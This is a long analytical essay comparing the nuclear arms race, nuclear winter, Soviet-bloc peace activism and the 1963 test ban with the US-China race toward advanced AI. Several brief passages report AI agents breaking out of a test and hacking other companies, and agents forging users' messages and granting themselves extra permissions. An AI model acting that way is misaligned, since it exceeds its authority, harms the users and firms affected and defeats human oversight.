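Sagan concluded that a country launching a first strike would be committing national suicide "even if the attacked nation does not lift a finger to retaliate". A strike on the other side's missiles, bomber bases and command posts would need between 2,200 and 4,500 warheads, and he put the threshold for a climatic catastrophe very roughly at 500 to 2,000. The wind might carry the smoke to the attacker's own territory within ten days. If Sagan was right, even the window of vulnerability gave Moscow no way to win.

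He recommended cutting both arsenals to a small percentage of their size. But he saw that generals might instead want small, accurate warheads that burrowed into the ground before exploding and started few fires. These would be ideal for a first strike, so the discovery could have led to a new arms race. He also recognised that the danger would deter only leaders who knew about it.

### A Soviet hoax?

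Vladimir Alexandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov, at the Soviet Academy of Sciences' computing centre, ran their own simulation with a three-dimensional model in which winds could carry the smoke around the globe. By the fortieth day after the simulated war, temperatures had fallen by between 15 and more than 40 degrees over much of the world. The two men had adapted an American climate model, so their work was not fully independent. Sagan called the simulation very crude but welcomed it as an independent confirmation.

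American officials did not know whether Soviet leaders believed any of this. An intelligence assessment in The Black Vault's *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter, December 1984* said analysts understood the Soviet research fairly well and knew the leaders' public statements but not their private views.

Sergei Tretyakov, a Russian intelligence officer who defected in 2000, claimed in Pete Earley's book *Comrade J* (2008) that the KGB had created the nuclear winter story to stop NATO from deploying Pershing II missiles. He said the KGB had ordered an alarming study from Soviet scientists and spread its contents through Western contacts, reaching the Swedish journal that published Crutzen and Birks. Tretyakov was repeating what others had told him, and no known documents support his account.

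His account of the theory's origin is very hard to believe. Scientists at Lawrence Livermore, one of the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, studied it themselves in August 1983. According to Portside's *Investigating the Climate Impacts of Nuclear War* (2024), they found that a war of 5,300 megatons could cut sunlight in the Northern Hemisphere by 90 per cent or more and cool the continents by up to 30 degrees. Edward Teller, who had helped found the laboratory, looked for ways to refute the theory but eventually wrote that nobody had ruled it out. A KGB hoax would have had to fool America's own bomb designers, who could check the physics.

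The Soviet government probably exploited the theory. It had good reason to promote research that embarrassed NATO, and a 1985 American technical report was titled *Soviet exploitation of the nuclear winter hypothesis*. But exploiting the theory is different from inventing it, just as handing out leaflets at the New York rally was different from creating the Freeze.

The American scientists also wanted publicity, though this does not affect their calculations. They announced their results at a conference weeks before the paper appeared. Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985), a sceptical account, reports a suggestion that the invasion of Grenada helped them, because reporters who had returned from the island with little news needed something else to write about.

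### From winter to autumn

In 1986 the climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider revised the calculations with a three-dimensional model that included the warming effect of the oceans and let rain wash out some of the smoke. In their model, a summer war cooled the northern continents by roughly 10 to 15 degrees, a result that became known as "nuclear autumn". They thought that human extinction was now very improbable, and doubted that there was any sharp threshold. They still expected crop failures that could kill more people than the explosions, many of them in countries that took no part in the war.

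Official American reports treated the danger as serious. In March 1986 *Nuclear Winter*, a report by the GAO, Congress's auditors, called the theory plausible but found large uncertainties about how a war would go, how cities would burn and how well the models worked. Two years later a study by several government agencies projected severe disruption of food production and distribution, according to the National Security Archive (2022).

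In 1991 Iraqi troops set fire to hundreds of Kuwaiti oil wells, and the smoke stayed too low to have the wide effects that Sagan had feared. But in 2007 Stenchikov, by then working in the United States, published a new study with Alan Robock and Luke Oman. In a modern climate model, 150 million tonnes of soot cooled the world by 7 or 8 degrees. The world was still 4 degrees colder ten years later, because sunlight heated the soot and lifted it above the rain. In 2018 scientists at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, simulated a war between India and Pakistan and found that much less soot would rise that high. The main dispute is therefore about how much would burn and how much soot the fires would send up. An attack on missile silos in farmland might not burn enough to ruin the attacker, while one that also set cities on fire probably would. Sagan was too confident that a first strike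 would be suicidal even without retaliation, but no attacker could have counted on him being wrong.

Reagan and Gorbachev both mentioned the theory. Reagan said in February 1985 that "a great many reputable scientists" thought nobody would win a nuclear war, as a Retro Report film shows. He compared such a war to the volcanic eruption that had brought snow in summer, and months later he and Gorbachev jointly declared that nobody could win one. But his defence department told Congress that the theory strengthened the case for existing policies, including the missile shield Reagan wanted. Gorbachev said in 2000 that models by Russian and American scientists had been a great stimulus to act. He was looking back after 15 years and had other reasons for wanting disarmament, including the cost of the arms race. Still, if his memory was accurate, a forecast that scientists on both sides had checked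 helped persuade at least one of the two governments.

### The suicide race

The physicist Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, makes a similar argument about AI. He wrote in *The Hopium Wars* in 2024 that the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, but in a "suicide race" both sides lose massively if either crosses the finish line. He was attacking a strategy Amodei had described, in which the democracies would build powerful AI first and then offer to share its benefits with countries that accepted their lead. Tegmark thinks this will fail because companies are closer to building AGI than to controlling it. He challenged anyone who disagreed to publish a plan for controlling AGI. He argued that a company with such a plan has no good reason to keep it secret, because even if the company lost the race, it would want the winner's AI to stay under control.

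A month later an official commission recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project" to build AGI. In *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, Tegmark (2024) called this a suicide race too.

In the model at the start of this section, Tegmark's view amounts to a chance of disaster close to 100 per cent. If it were exactly 100, no country could gain by racing, because it would not matter who built the machine. But at 90 per cent, a country whose rival was already racing would still do slightly better by joining in, scoring −81 instead of −82. Tegmark quotes the film *WarGames*: "the only winning move is not to play". One reader replied that the winning move is agreement, which is quite different from not playing. Tegmark's own proposal starts with separate national laws, under which each country would set safety standards for AI, as it does for drugs and aircraft. AGI would have to wait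 until its makers could show that they controlled it. He expects both the American and Chinese governments to adopt such standards out of self-interest.

### Three risks of racing

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that America would face three dangers in a race with China: it might lose, the race might start a war, or AI might escape everyone's control. Their argument does not depend on disaster being nearly certain.

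The risk of losing is by itself a weak argument against racing, since a country that stays out of a race is even less likely to win it. The argument is stronger if, as Rendall and colleagues believe, China is not yet racing to superintelligence, because America could then start a race and lose it.

A race could lead to war in several ways. Armed forces would automate faster, leaving their leaders less time to think in a crisis. Because AI is hard to measure, each side could overestimate its own strength. If one country seemed about to find all the other's missile submarines, or to build a perfect missile defence, the other might attack while it still could. Competition over Taiwan and its chip factories would add to the risk of war. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either country would risk nuclear war over what looked like harmless computing, but they think this could change if one side's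 AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

Their third danger, the one Tegmark fears, is that companies in a hurry have less time for safety research and more reason to keep secrets, and the least cautious developer may decide what happens to everybody. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind. A government that did so would be making the same choice as the father in Reagan's story about his little girls, but for everybody's children.

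Some people think the danger is a reason to race. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made much the same case for a large lead as Anthropic makes now. Rendall and colleagues answer that he assumes both that China would not attack before America won and that an American government would care enough about safety to use part of the lead to improve it. Judging by Amodei's proposals, at least one leading company would like to use the lead this way, but he thinks the company needs a law to do so, and the president has called the danger a hoax.

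### How far AI resembles the bomb

After Hiroshima, nobody had to forecast what one nuclear weapon could do to a city, but no AI has yet escaped human control on a scale that threatens a country. There is evidence of smaller failures, such as the OpenAI agents that broke out of a test and hacked into other companies. In a 2023 survey, 40 per cent of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have more concrete evidence.

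Nuclear winter is a closer parallel to the danger of losing control of AI than Hiroshima is, because it was also a forecast, and only a nuclear war could have tested it fully. But it concerned smoke, sunlight and temperature, so scientists at Livermore and in Moscow could each model it on a computer and compare results. Researchers have no comparable model of how an AI might escape control. Their probabilities are mostly personal judgements, so a Chinese official who doubts an American estimate of 10 per cent can't check it by rerunning a model.

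The possible rewards also differ. Team B had claimed that Soviet leaders thought they could win a nuclear war, but hardly anybody in the West expected to be better off after one. The winner of an AI race might expect wealth, cures for diseases and military supremacy, so a leader could accept some risk of disaster to gain them. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* argues that an advantage this large encourages each side to launch an unsafe system before the other does. It calls this the "suicide region", in which both governments know the technology is dangerous but fear the rival more. Tan's *The Suicide Region* also tries to explain why both countries invest faster despite the danger, when under standard investment theory great uncertainty should make them wait.

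The commentator Hunter Ash makes a related point about cheating. A country can build nuclear weapons without using them, and can retaliate if its rival uses some. With AGI, he says, building the weapon and firing it are the same act, so a country that honoured a treaty could do nothing if its rival secretly built AGI and kept it under control. He concludes that deterrence fails unless the chance of disaster is well above 50 per cent. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* replies that this figure is right only if disaster would be no worse than victory would be good, and that the main difficulty is making sure the other side complies. This is a good objection to the figure, but Ash's worry about secret projects remains, and only verification can address it.

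### If the rival wins

Many supporters of racing think a Chinese victory would be a catastrophe in its own right. Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, who favours cooperation with China, quotes Aschenbrenner's line that "the torch of liberty will not survive Xi getting AGI first". Amadori and colleagues quote Hendrycks and his co-authors as saying that AI surveillance might make a totalitarian regime unshakable, and that a country with the only superintelligence might overwhelm others as the conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs. A reader of Tegmark's essay suspected that the real disagreement was that Amodei worried more about permanent dictatorship and Tegmark more about losing control.

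Permanent dictatorship could be almost as bad as the disaster that restraint is meant to prevent. But even if the model deducts 80 points for losing and 90 for disaster, a country facing a 20 per cent chance of disaster should still hold back if it is at least 78 per cent sure that its rival will too.

Extinction may also be much worse than defeat. Sagan pointed out that it would prevent the lives of perhaps 500 trillion future people, while a tyranny may end. The girls in Reagan's story would probably have outlived Soviet communism, which collapsed less than nine years after he told the story. The Soviet collapse is less reassuring if Anthropic is right that powerful AI would free dictators from depending on their own people.

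An American victory would not remove the danger of dictatorship. Rendall and colleagues note that whoever had sole control of superintelligence could use it against people at home. Nonzero's *Fear not the Chinese bots* says that America could also lose without being overtaken, if it rushed out AI that caused unemployment and political chaos while a more cautious China stayed stable. The article cites China's strict AI rules, but acknowledges that they may be meant to keep research under government control rather than to slow it.

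The two countries could reduce the danger without slowing down. No government wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so Rendall and colleagues suggest that America share its methods for keeping AI safe, as it shared information with Moscow about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. But an AI that its owners can control is also more useful to their army.

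## Pressure on only one side? Independent activism in the Soviet bloc and in China

Leaders who fear a technology may still do nothing until somebody pressures them. According to premise 4, only the leaders of open societies face such pressure, so a movement that asks both sides to stop will in practice weaken its own side. After Scandinavian women organised a peace march from Copenhagen to Paris in 1981, critics made much the same argument by telling them to go and march in Moscow.

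In July 1982, around 300 marchers travelled from Stockholm to Minsk by way of Leningrad and Moscow, with slogans against nuclear weapons in both East and West. Stead and Grunberg (1982), in *Moscow Independent Peace Group*, describe large crowds joining the march in Leningrad and older women weeping at the banners. But the Soviet organisers would not let the march end in Moscow, saying this would look like a direct threat to the government. They also worked hard to keep the visitors away from a small group of Muscovites who wanted to march with them.

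### The official movement

The marchers' hosts belonged to the Soviet Peace Committee. For years it had given distinguished cosmonauts, polar explorers and artists prestigious posts with little work. After NATO decided in 1979 to deploy new missiles, Soviet officials gave the committee a larger part in foreign policy. Its chairman, Yuri Zhukov, was a political commentator for Pravda and a member of the Soviet parliament. He claimed that more than 60 million people had attended the committee's rallies and meetings in May and June 1982, which would be over a fifth of the Soviet population.

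These events put no pressure on Moscow. Mikhail Ostrovsky, a dental technician who emigrated that summer, said that people could take part only if they were invited, and that they could not refuse an invitation. The handmade signs amazed him when he saw Western protests on Soviet television. According to The Press's *K.G.B. clamps down on group* (1982), official peace groups never departed from the Kremlin's view that the United States alone was responsible for the arms race.

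The people at the rallies may still have been sincere. Many had lived through a war that killed some 20 million Soviet citizens. But the memory of that war also made them glad to have nuclear weapons as protection against the Americans, and no Soviet newspaper questioned whether the SS-20s made them safer.

### The Moscow Trust Group

On 4 June 1982 eleven people announced an independent peace group at a press conference in the Moscow flat of Sergei Batovrin, a young artist. They called it the Group to Establish Trust between the USSR and the USA. Most members were scientists or engineers.

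In their founding appeal, translated in the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe's *Documents of the Soviet Groups to Establish Trust* (1984), they accused neither government of aggressive intentions. They asked for four-sided talks in which ordinary Soviet and American citizens would join both governments as equals. They also asked scientists to develop a common mathematical method for comparing the two arsenals, which might have reduced arguments about parity.

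The group then collected proposals from Soviet citizens. One was that Soviet and American families, including those of political leaders, exchange children during the school holidays, since neither government would launch a surprise attack on its own children. Others suggested live television debates with questions by telephone, a Soviet-American marriage bureau and cheaper international calls, which cost the average worker seven hours' pay per minute. The group also wanted an end to nuclear tests and a nuclear-free Moscow. None of these proposals required the Soviet Union to disarm alone, and the members said they supported its policy on nuclear disarmament.

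The authorities treated them as enemies anyway. Within about a week they had cut off telephones and confined three members to their flats. In July, as the Scandinavians approached, police arrested two professors, Yuri Medvedkov and Yuri Khronopulo, who spent 15 days in custody for hooliganism. Zhukov told British campaigners that the pair had beaten a woman on a bus. The group said a woman had pushed Khronopulo at a station and shouted at him to take his hands off her.

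On 5 August the authorities seized 88 of Batovrin's anti-war paintings, and the next day they put him in a psychiatric hospital, where he had to take 21 pills a day. They released him about a month later, after protests from abroad. In October they arrested another member, Oleg Radzinsky, for anti-Soviet propaganda, and a court later convicted him. By 1984 Batovrin was in exile in New York, and the physicist Valery Godyak had just joined him abroad (Spencer, 1984, *Members of Trust Group visit Ontario*). That August, police arrested about 50 members, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief*.

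The group survived all this. It had branches in Leningrad, Riga, Lvov and elsewhere, and the Iofe Foundation's *Group "Trust" ("Movement for the establishment of trust between East and West")* records appeals up to 1987. But it was never large. The Peace Calendar's *Independent peace movement* (1983) reports that it had 900 signatures by October 1982, and that a year later its exiled representatives claimed 2,000 active independents across the country. The New York rally of June 1982 drew about 500 times even that number.

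About half of the group's founders were refuseniks, people to whom the government had refused permission to emigrate, and some Western activists at first wondered whether they were using the peace campaign to draw attention to their visa cases. A British geographer who had spent two long evenings with Medvedkov that June had never heard him mention emigrating. Ostrovsky, who had been waiting for a visa since 1978, said that he had given up trying to emigrate when he joined. The government gave him one about a month after the group went public. If other members mainly wanted to leave, the authorities could easily get rid of them in the same way.

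Soviet officials told the Scandinavian marchers that the group's members were drunks and provocateurs working for the CIA. The marchers decided not to seek a meeting, and only one of them, Danielle Grunberg from Britain, visited the group, along with two journalists, while ten KGB men waited outside in cars. So foreigners could march through Soviet cities only on terms their hosts accepted, and Soviet citizens who said much the same things could not join them. Premise 4 was right that there was little freedom to protest in the Soviet Union.

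### East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Poland

In East Germany, the Protestant churches gave independent campaigners some shelter. Police made young people remove the campaigners' "Swords into Ploughshares" badge, even though it showed a statue that the Soviet Union had given to the United Nations. In early 1982, more than 2,000 people signed the Berlin Appeal, which called for a nuclear-free Europe. That February, 5,000 young people attended a peace forum in a Dresden church. Peace Magazine's *The Independent Peace Movements in Eastern Europe* calls the forum the largest independent peace action in the region and reports that the audience hissed a bishop who opposed the appeal.

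When NATO's new missiles arrived, the East German authorities arrested or deported several hundred people who had campaigned against Soviet missiles. Kaldor (1993) argues from such cases in *When peace invaded the East* that Western rearmament helped Communist hardliners by letting them present repression as a defence against an outside threat. If so, the West could worsen the imbalance in premise 4 by ignoring protesters and building missiles. But the hardliners had plenty of other reasons to arrest people, and they had also done so during détente.

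Charter 77, the main opposition group in Czechoslovakia, began in 1977 by asking the government to respect the human rights it had promised to protect. Those who signed its manifesto lost their professional jobs and risked prison. Jiří Dienstbier, a former journalist, was working as a furnace stoker when he gave an interview for Peace Magazine's *A Talk With a Samizdat Writer*. Members were wary of the word "peace", which their government used constantly. In *What do we actually want when we want peace?*, the philosopher Hejdánek followed Spinoza in distinguishing real peace from the quiet of people beaten into submission.

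Poland's Freedom and Peace movement, founded in 1985, grew out of support for young men who refused military service. Jacek Czaputowicz, one of its leaders, wrote that the main threat to peace was Europe's division into irreconcilable political systems, more than weapons. Szulecki (2013), in *Freedom and Peace Are Indivisible*, describes the movement as "sitting astride the barricade" between East and West because it worked closely with foreign groups. The government jailed several members, but in 1988 gave conscientious objectors a civilian alternative to the army.

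That was a real concession to an independent peace movement in a Communist country. Strikes and a failing economy had already weakened the government, and the concession had no effect on nuclear weapons, which Moscow controlled. But it shows that closed societies differ in how much pressure they allow, and that this can change.

### Thompson's answer

E. P. Thompson, a British historian who had left the Communist Party in 1956, thought the imbalance was a reason for Western campaigners to help those in the East. In April 1980 he drafted the appeal that launched European Nuclear Disarmament (END). The appeal called for a nuclear-free Europe and asked citizens on both sides to act as though the continent were already united, and to learn to be loyal "to each other" instead of to East or West. END's slogan was "no cruise, no Pershing II, no SS-20s".

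END's members could not vote in the Soviet Union, but they had some leverage there because Soviet officials wanted the goodwill of the Western peace movement, which they hoped would stop NATO's missiles. END could therefore embarrass these officials by taking up the cases of people they arrested. In June 1982 its London group wrote to the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, asking him to let the Trust Group register and quoting the article of the Soviet constitution that guaranteed freedom of assembly. CND also protested against the July arrests, and SANE and other American groups demanded Batovrin's release.

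This clearly angered Zhukov. Late in 1982 he sent Western campaigners a letter accusing them of fuelling the Cold War by opposing both sides' weapons. He particularly disliked the idea of "equal responsibility" for the arms race. He also complained about their ties with dissidents and his committee's exclusion from planning a major meeting in West Berlin. Ken Coates of the Bertrand Russell Peace Foundation, which had helped to launch END, replied that "the price of a nonaligned movement is that it be nonaligned", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *West European and Soviet peace movements wage war of words*. In December 1983, by contrast, Zhukov sent CND's general secretary a friendly letter inviting the group to cooperate more closely (*Letter, Yuri Zhukov, President of the Soviet Peace Committee, to Bruce Kent*, 1983).

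END's policy was to talk to anybody, official or independent, including Zhukov's committee, as long as it could raise awkward subjects such as Afghanistan and the SS-20s. This policy was hard to carry out. Official committees came to the END convention at Perugia in 1984, but their governments kept independent activists at home. Some Western activists stood silently on the stage with red cloth over their mouths. A new network then proposed to work mainly with independents.

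Thompson was against it. According to Ivancheva's thesis for the Central European University, he feared that breaking with the officials would expose independents to harsher repression, limit END to a few well-known intellectuals who wrote partly for Western readers, and damage its relations with CND. When some of his colleagues took part in the network anyway, he resigned until END withdrew from it. His position was defensible, but it meant that END kept meeting the officials whose colleagues were imprisoning its friends.

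### Havel's doubts

The playwright Václav Havel, the best-known member of Charter 77, wrote "Anatomy of a Reticence" in the spring of 1985 for END's next convention, in Amsterdam. The Czechoslovak government would not let him leave the country to attend. He wanted to explain why dissidents were so cautious with Western visitors who had come to help them.

Embarrassment was part of the reason. According to Wade's (1986) summary of the essay in *A Czech View of the Western Peace Movement*, decades of compulsory peace parades had made Czechs stop paying attention to talk of peace. They had no say in how their own country was run, and a dissident who announced what the superpowers should do with their missiles feared looking ridiculous as well as going to prison.

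Havel's deeper disagreement was about what causes war. He thought most dissidents would agree that opposing weapons alone could not prevent it, and that a lasting peace between countries depended on free and peaceful societies within them. They also worried that disarmament talks made repressive governments look respectable. He reminded his readers of Munich, where Britain and France had given way to Hitler in 1938, and asked what to think of a European peace movement that barely noticed the Soviet war in Afghanistan. The question was unfair to END, which had made a point of raising Afghanistan with Soviet officials, but it was reasonable to ask of the movement as a whole.

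Havel agreed with the part of premise 4 that said the absence of freedom in the East made Europe less safe. Ronald Reagan concluded from this that the West had to arm, while Havel concluded that Western campaigners should treat human rights as part of their own cause. But Havel's argument creates a difficulty for mutual restraint, because if peace has to wait until every government is answerable to its people, any agreement with a closed society will seem premature. Havel did not go that far, and he was probably right not to, since Washington and Moscow signed the missile treaty of 1987 while Communist parties still governed the entire bloc.

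### What the dialogue gained

Opposing both blocs gave Western campaigners a good reply to people who told them to go to Moscow. Coates thought only a non-aligned movement could win enough public support to stop NATO's missiles, but it did not win enough. Margaret Thatcher and Helmut Kohl, who both backed the missiles, won elections in 1983, and deployment began on time. Many Western newspapers had also shown little interest in the Trust Group's proposals. Stead and Grunberg complain in their pamphlet that some of these newspapers, and Reagan, used the group's treatment only as an example of Soviet hypocrisy.

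The effect on the Western movement is easier to see. Szulecki argues that dissidents persuaded it to move from disarmament alone towards "indivisible peace", the idea that neither peace nor freedom is secure without the other. A joint East-West memorandum of 1986, *Giving Real Life to Helsinki Accords*, blamed both military blocs for the arms race and accused both superpowers of violating human rights in their spheres of influence.

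In the East, END probably helped some individuals. Kaldor, one of its leading members, says it put considerable pressure on governments to free prisoners and tolerate independent groups. Batovrin's release is consistent with this, though nobody has shown that foreign letters caused it. She also says Janusz Onyszkiewicz became Poland's defence minister after Communism because he had learned so much about defence from discussions with Western campaigners. Dienstbier became Czechoslovakia's foreign minister, and Rainer Eppelmann, who helped write the Berlin Appeal, was briefly East Germany's minister of defence.

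But those careers came after 1989, and premise 4 concerns pressure on governments before then. The Trust Group could not have forced the Kremlin to remove any missiles. Kaldor's larger claim is that the movement's ideas reached Mikhail Gorbachev and his officials, which would be influence through persuasion rather than pressure.

### China's experts

An independent movement against advanced AI would have great difficulty operating in China. Organisations must register with the state and normally need an official body to sponsor them. A law that took effect in 2017 puts foreign non-profits under police supervision. Demonstrators need police permission. No public campaign for a pause is known to exist on the mainland.

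China nevertheless has a debate about AI safety. Since 2023, senior Chinese and Western scientists have met in the International Dialogues on AI Safety. In Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on a set of "red lines", including that no AI should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. They met again in Shanghai in July 2025. A leading Chinese participant, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, has won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. He and several other prominent Chinese academics signed the October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, whereas people in Moscow in 1982 had their telephones cut off for asking for much less.

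But scientists like Yao are hardly outsiders. Tsinghua is a state university, and the Chinese government values his advice. Much of the country's AI safety work takes place in similar institutions. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, brings together universities and state-backed laboratories and represents China in exchanges with foreign safety institutes. Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing, is perhaps the nearest thing to an independent group. It does research and advises companies but doesn't organise protests. In 2025 it helped the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory write a framework for managing the risks of frontier AI.

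Chinese universities also discuss whether a pause is a good idea. In June 2026 Anthropic published a report called *When AI Builds Itself*, which suggested that leading laboratories in several countries slow down or pause together if each could verify that the others were doing the same. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) was sceptical. It pointed out that Anthropic had filed to go public three days earlier and released a powerful new model five days later. Its stronger objection was that AI models change every few months, so the technology could pass through several generations while diplomats were still negotiating. Many of the critics it quoted were American, including David Sacks and Sam Altman.

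The discussion also reaches a wider public. In September 2026 the Chinese business site Huxiu published *中美AI具体谈了什么？* ("What specifically did China and the US discuss about AI?"), which described AI agents that had forged users' messages and given themselves extra permissions. The article said that finance and aviation had international rules and regulators while AI had none, and that no outside inspector could check how serious an accident had been.

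Its two most alarming examples, though, were an OpenAI experiment and a mistake by the American military, and the Fudan analysis examined the motives of an American company. A Chinese writer can evidently discuss the loss of human control in public, but these articles are weaker evidence that the same writer could accuse the Chinese government of recklessness or call for people to gather outside DeepSeek. The Soviet Peace Committee also found it easiest to see danger on the other side. Still, China's debate is freer than the committee's was, since Yao and his colleagues have endorsed limits that would bind Chinese laboratories as well.

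### Does Beijing need to be pushed?

The Soviet Union halted its nuclear tests in 1985, although no Soviet movement was strong enough to force it to. So the assumption behind Premise 4, that a government without protesters has no reason to stop, was not always true of the Soviet Union. An authoritarian government can fear war, an accident or ruinous expense even without public pressure.

China's leaders have a particular reason to worry about AI, because their system depends on control. In his April 2025 speech to the party leadership, Xi Jinping said that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and called for early-warning and emergency-response systems. The official AI safety framework published that September lists loss of human control among the dangers. Beijing has also shown that it can discipline rich technology companies. In 2020 it stopped the financial company Ant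 Group from going public days before its shares were due to start trading. An American president who wanted to slow AI, by contrast, would face lawsuits and lobbyists, and might need the support of a large public movement.

But China's leaders may be more afraid that AI will weaken the party than that it will escape human control. Rules introduced in 2023 require companies to submit public chatbots to security assessments and ensure that they uphold "core socialist values". The rules show that Beijing will accept some disadvantages to keep AI from weakening the party's hold on the public, but not that it would give up a more powerful model because the model might escape its makers' control, particularly if it expected the model to strengthen the party or the army. The party might even conclude that it needed advanced AI to stay in power.

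Chinese leaders sometimes respond to the public. In November 2022 people in several cities protested against Covid restrictions, and the government abandoned most of them within weeks, although the restrictions were also failing and hurting the economy. Superintelligence is a much more remote grievance than being confined at home, so for now any pressure for restraint will probably come from scientists and officials, who can make their case only while the leadership is willing to listen.

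This means China could decide to slow down without a domestic protest movement, but could also reverse that decision more easily. If Beijing signed an agreement and later broke it, American campaigners could not count on Chinese ones to object.

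## Small agreements between rivals, from the 1963 test ban to the 2026 AI talks

Premise 5, that no acceptable deal is on offer, is easier to check than the other four, because governments usually announce what they have agreed. Washington and Moscow signed two agreements within a year of nearly going to war over Cuba. Between 2024 and 2026, Washington and Beijing reached several understandings about AI during a dispute over chips. All these deals were possible largely because they were small.

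A narrow deal can suit two governments that distrust each other. If each can check compliance with its own equipment, they don't have to argue about inspectors. If the deal restricts something neither badly wants to do, neither gives up an advantage it values. And if both fear the same accident, a government that cheats also puts itself in more danger.

As a rough rule, a government has reason to keep an agreement if G is less than p × C, where G is what it would gain by cheating, p is the chance that its rival would notice, and C is what it would lose if caught. For a nuclear test in the atmosphere, p is close to 1, and G is small if scientists can do most of the same experiments underground. For secret training of a frontier AI model, p is uncertain and G may be enormous. Two governments could therefore agree to stop the tests but refuse to stop the training, even if they trusted each other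 equally in both cases.

### The hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the American and Soviet governments had no quick way to communicate. The Soviet ambassador in Washington gave his coded telegrams to a Western Union bicycle messenger. American officials needed about 12 hours to receive and decode one long letter from Khrushchev. When he decided to withdraw his missiles, he had the decision read out on Moscow radio because that was quicker.

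On 20 June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up the hotline, a direct link between their governments. It was a teleprinter, not the red telephone shown in films, because officials thought leaders would misunderstand each other less in writing. Each side wrote in its own language. Each also gave the other the tapes needed to decode its messages, so neither had to reveal its more sensitive codes.

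The hotline was a very easy agreement to make because it cost little, favoured neither side, and let operators tell at once if the other end had stopped working. Its first serious use came in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its neighbours. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship by mistake, President Lyndon Johnson told Moscow that the American planes heading for the area were only going to investigate. Without that message, Soviet commanders might have misread the planes' purpose.

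### Leaving out the hard part

Ten days before the hotline agreement, Kennedy had given a speech at American University in Washington. He asked Americans to re-examine their attitudes to the Soviet Union and announced that American, British and Soviet negotiators would soon meet in Moscow to discuss a test ban. He also promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. The promise was close to what Charles Osgood had recommended a year earlier, a small public step that the United States could easily reverse. It also required the United States to give up little, because American scientists had just finished a long series of atmospheric tests. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* notes that the Soviet government broadcast a translation of the whole speech and let its newspapers print it.

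Kennedy wanted to ban all tests, which would have reopened the quarrel over inspections. On 2 July Khrushchev said he would accept a ban that still allowed underground tests. Western governments had offered him such a ban in 1959 and 1962, and he had refused both times. By 1963 the Cuban missile crisis had frightened him, his scientists had completed their own series of atmospheric tests, and he was quarrelling openly with China, whose leaders thought him too soft on the West. Historians still disagree about which of these did most to change his mind.

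His earlier position may not have been entirely serious. Alexander Akalovsky, an American official who worked on the talks, recalled in an oral history published by a diplomats' association (ADST, 2016) that Moscow pressed for a permanent ban in the 1950s because it knew Washington would refuse. If he was right, a public offer is weak evidence that a deal is available, because a government can safely propose what it expects its rival to reject. Akalovsky also remembered big demonstrations in 1958, mainly in England, and pressure to stop at least the atmospheric tests. The two governments eventually agreed to the part of the movement's demand that was easiest for them.

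Negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July 1963 and in ten days agreed to ban nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. According to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, a country could still test underground as long as no radioactive debris left its territory. The treaty provided for no inspectors, and any country could withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. Kennedy told the Senate that the treaty prohibited only the tests "that we ourselves can police".

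China, which was about to test its first bomb, denounced the 1963 treaty as a fraud. It exploded that bomb in the atmosphere in October 1964 and continued atmospheric testing until 1980. Washington and Moscow could accept the treaty easily, partly because they had already done the tests it banned, but a country starting late could see it as a way to keep it behind. Beijing now makes a similar complaint about American chip controls.

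### The Senate's price

Kennedy needed the military's support to win the votes of two-thirds of the Senate. In a statement of 12 August, listed in the U.S. State Department's *August 1963*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff noted their concerns but supported the treaty. They wanted the laboratories kept open and ready to resume atmospheric tests, and they wanted a large programme of underground tests. In September Kennedy assured the Senate's leaders that he would carry out the underground programme vigorously.

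On 24 September the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, with 25 of the 33 Republicans in favour. Kennedy had hoped to end nuclear testing altogether, but he won support for a partial ban by promising to carry out plenty of the tests it still allowed. According to FAS (1999), his speechwriter Theodore Sorensen still considered the treaty a great success so soon after the Cuban missile crisis, although it fell short of what Kennedy had asked for in his American University speech.

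### What the treaty changed

UN scientists estimate that the average person's annual radiation dose from nuclear tests peaked in 1963 and had dropped by more than 90 per cent by the end of the century. Burr and Montford's *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* cites an American government study that linked atmospheric tests to cancer deaths, and suggests that the treaty was a major success for public health. The superpowers had already stopped testing in the atmosphere at the end of 1962, so the treaty's achievement was to keep them from starting again. They had also stopped in 1958, without a treaty, but resumed less than three years later.

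The arms race hardly slowed. The United States carried out about 330 nuclear tests before the signing and about 700 after it. The Soviet Union went from two underground tests to almost 500. In November 1971 the Americans exploded a warhead of just under five megatons under an Alaskan island, the largest underground test they ever conducted, according to the National Security Archive's *The Test Ban Challenge*. It was nearly 3,000 times as powerful as Rainier, the first bomb they had tested inside a mountain. Scientists also used underground tests to develop most of the warheads that the Freeze later tried to stop.

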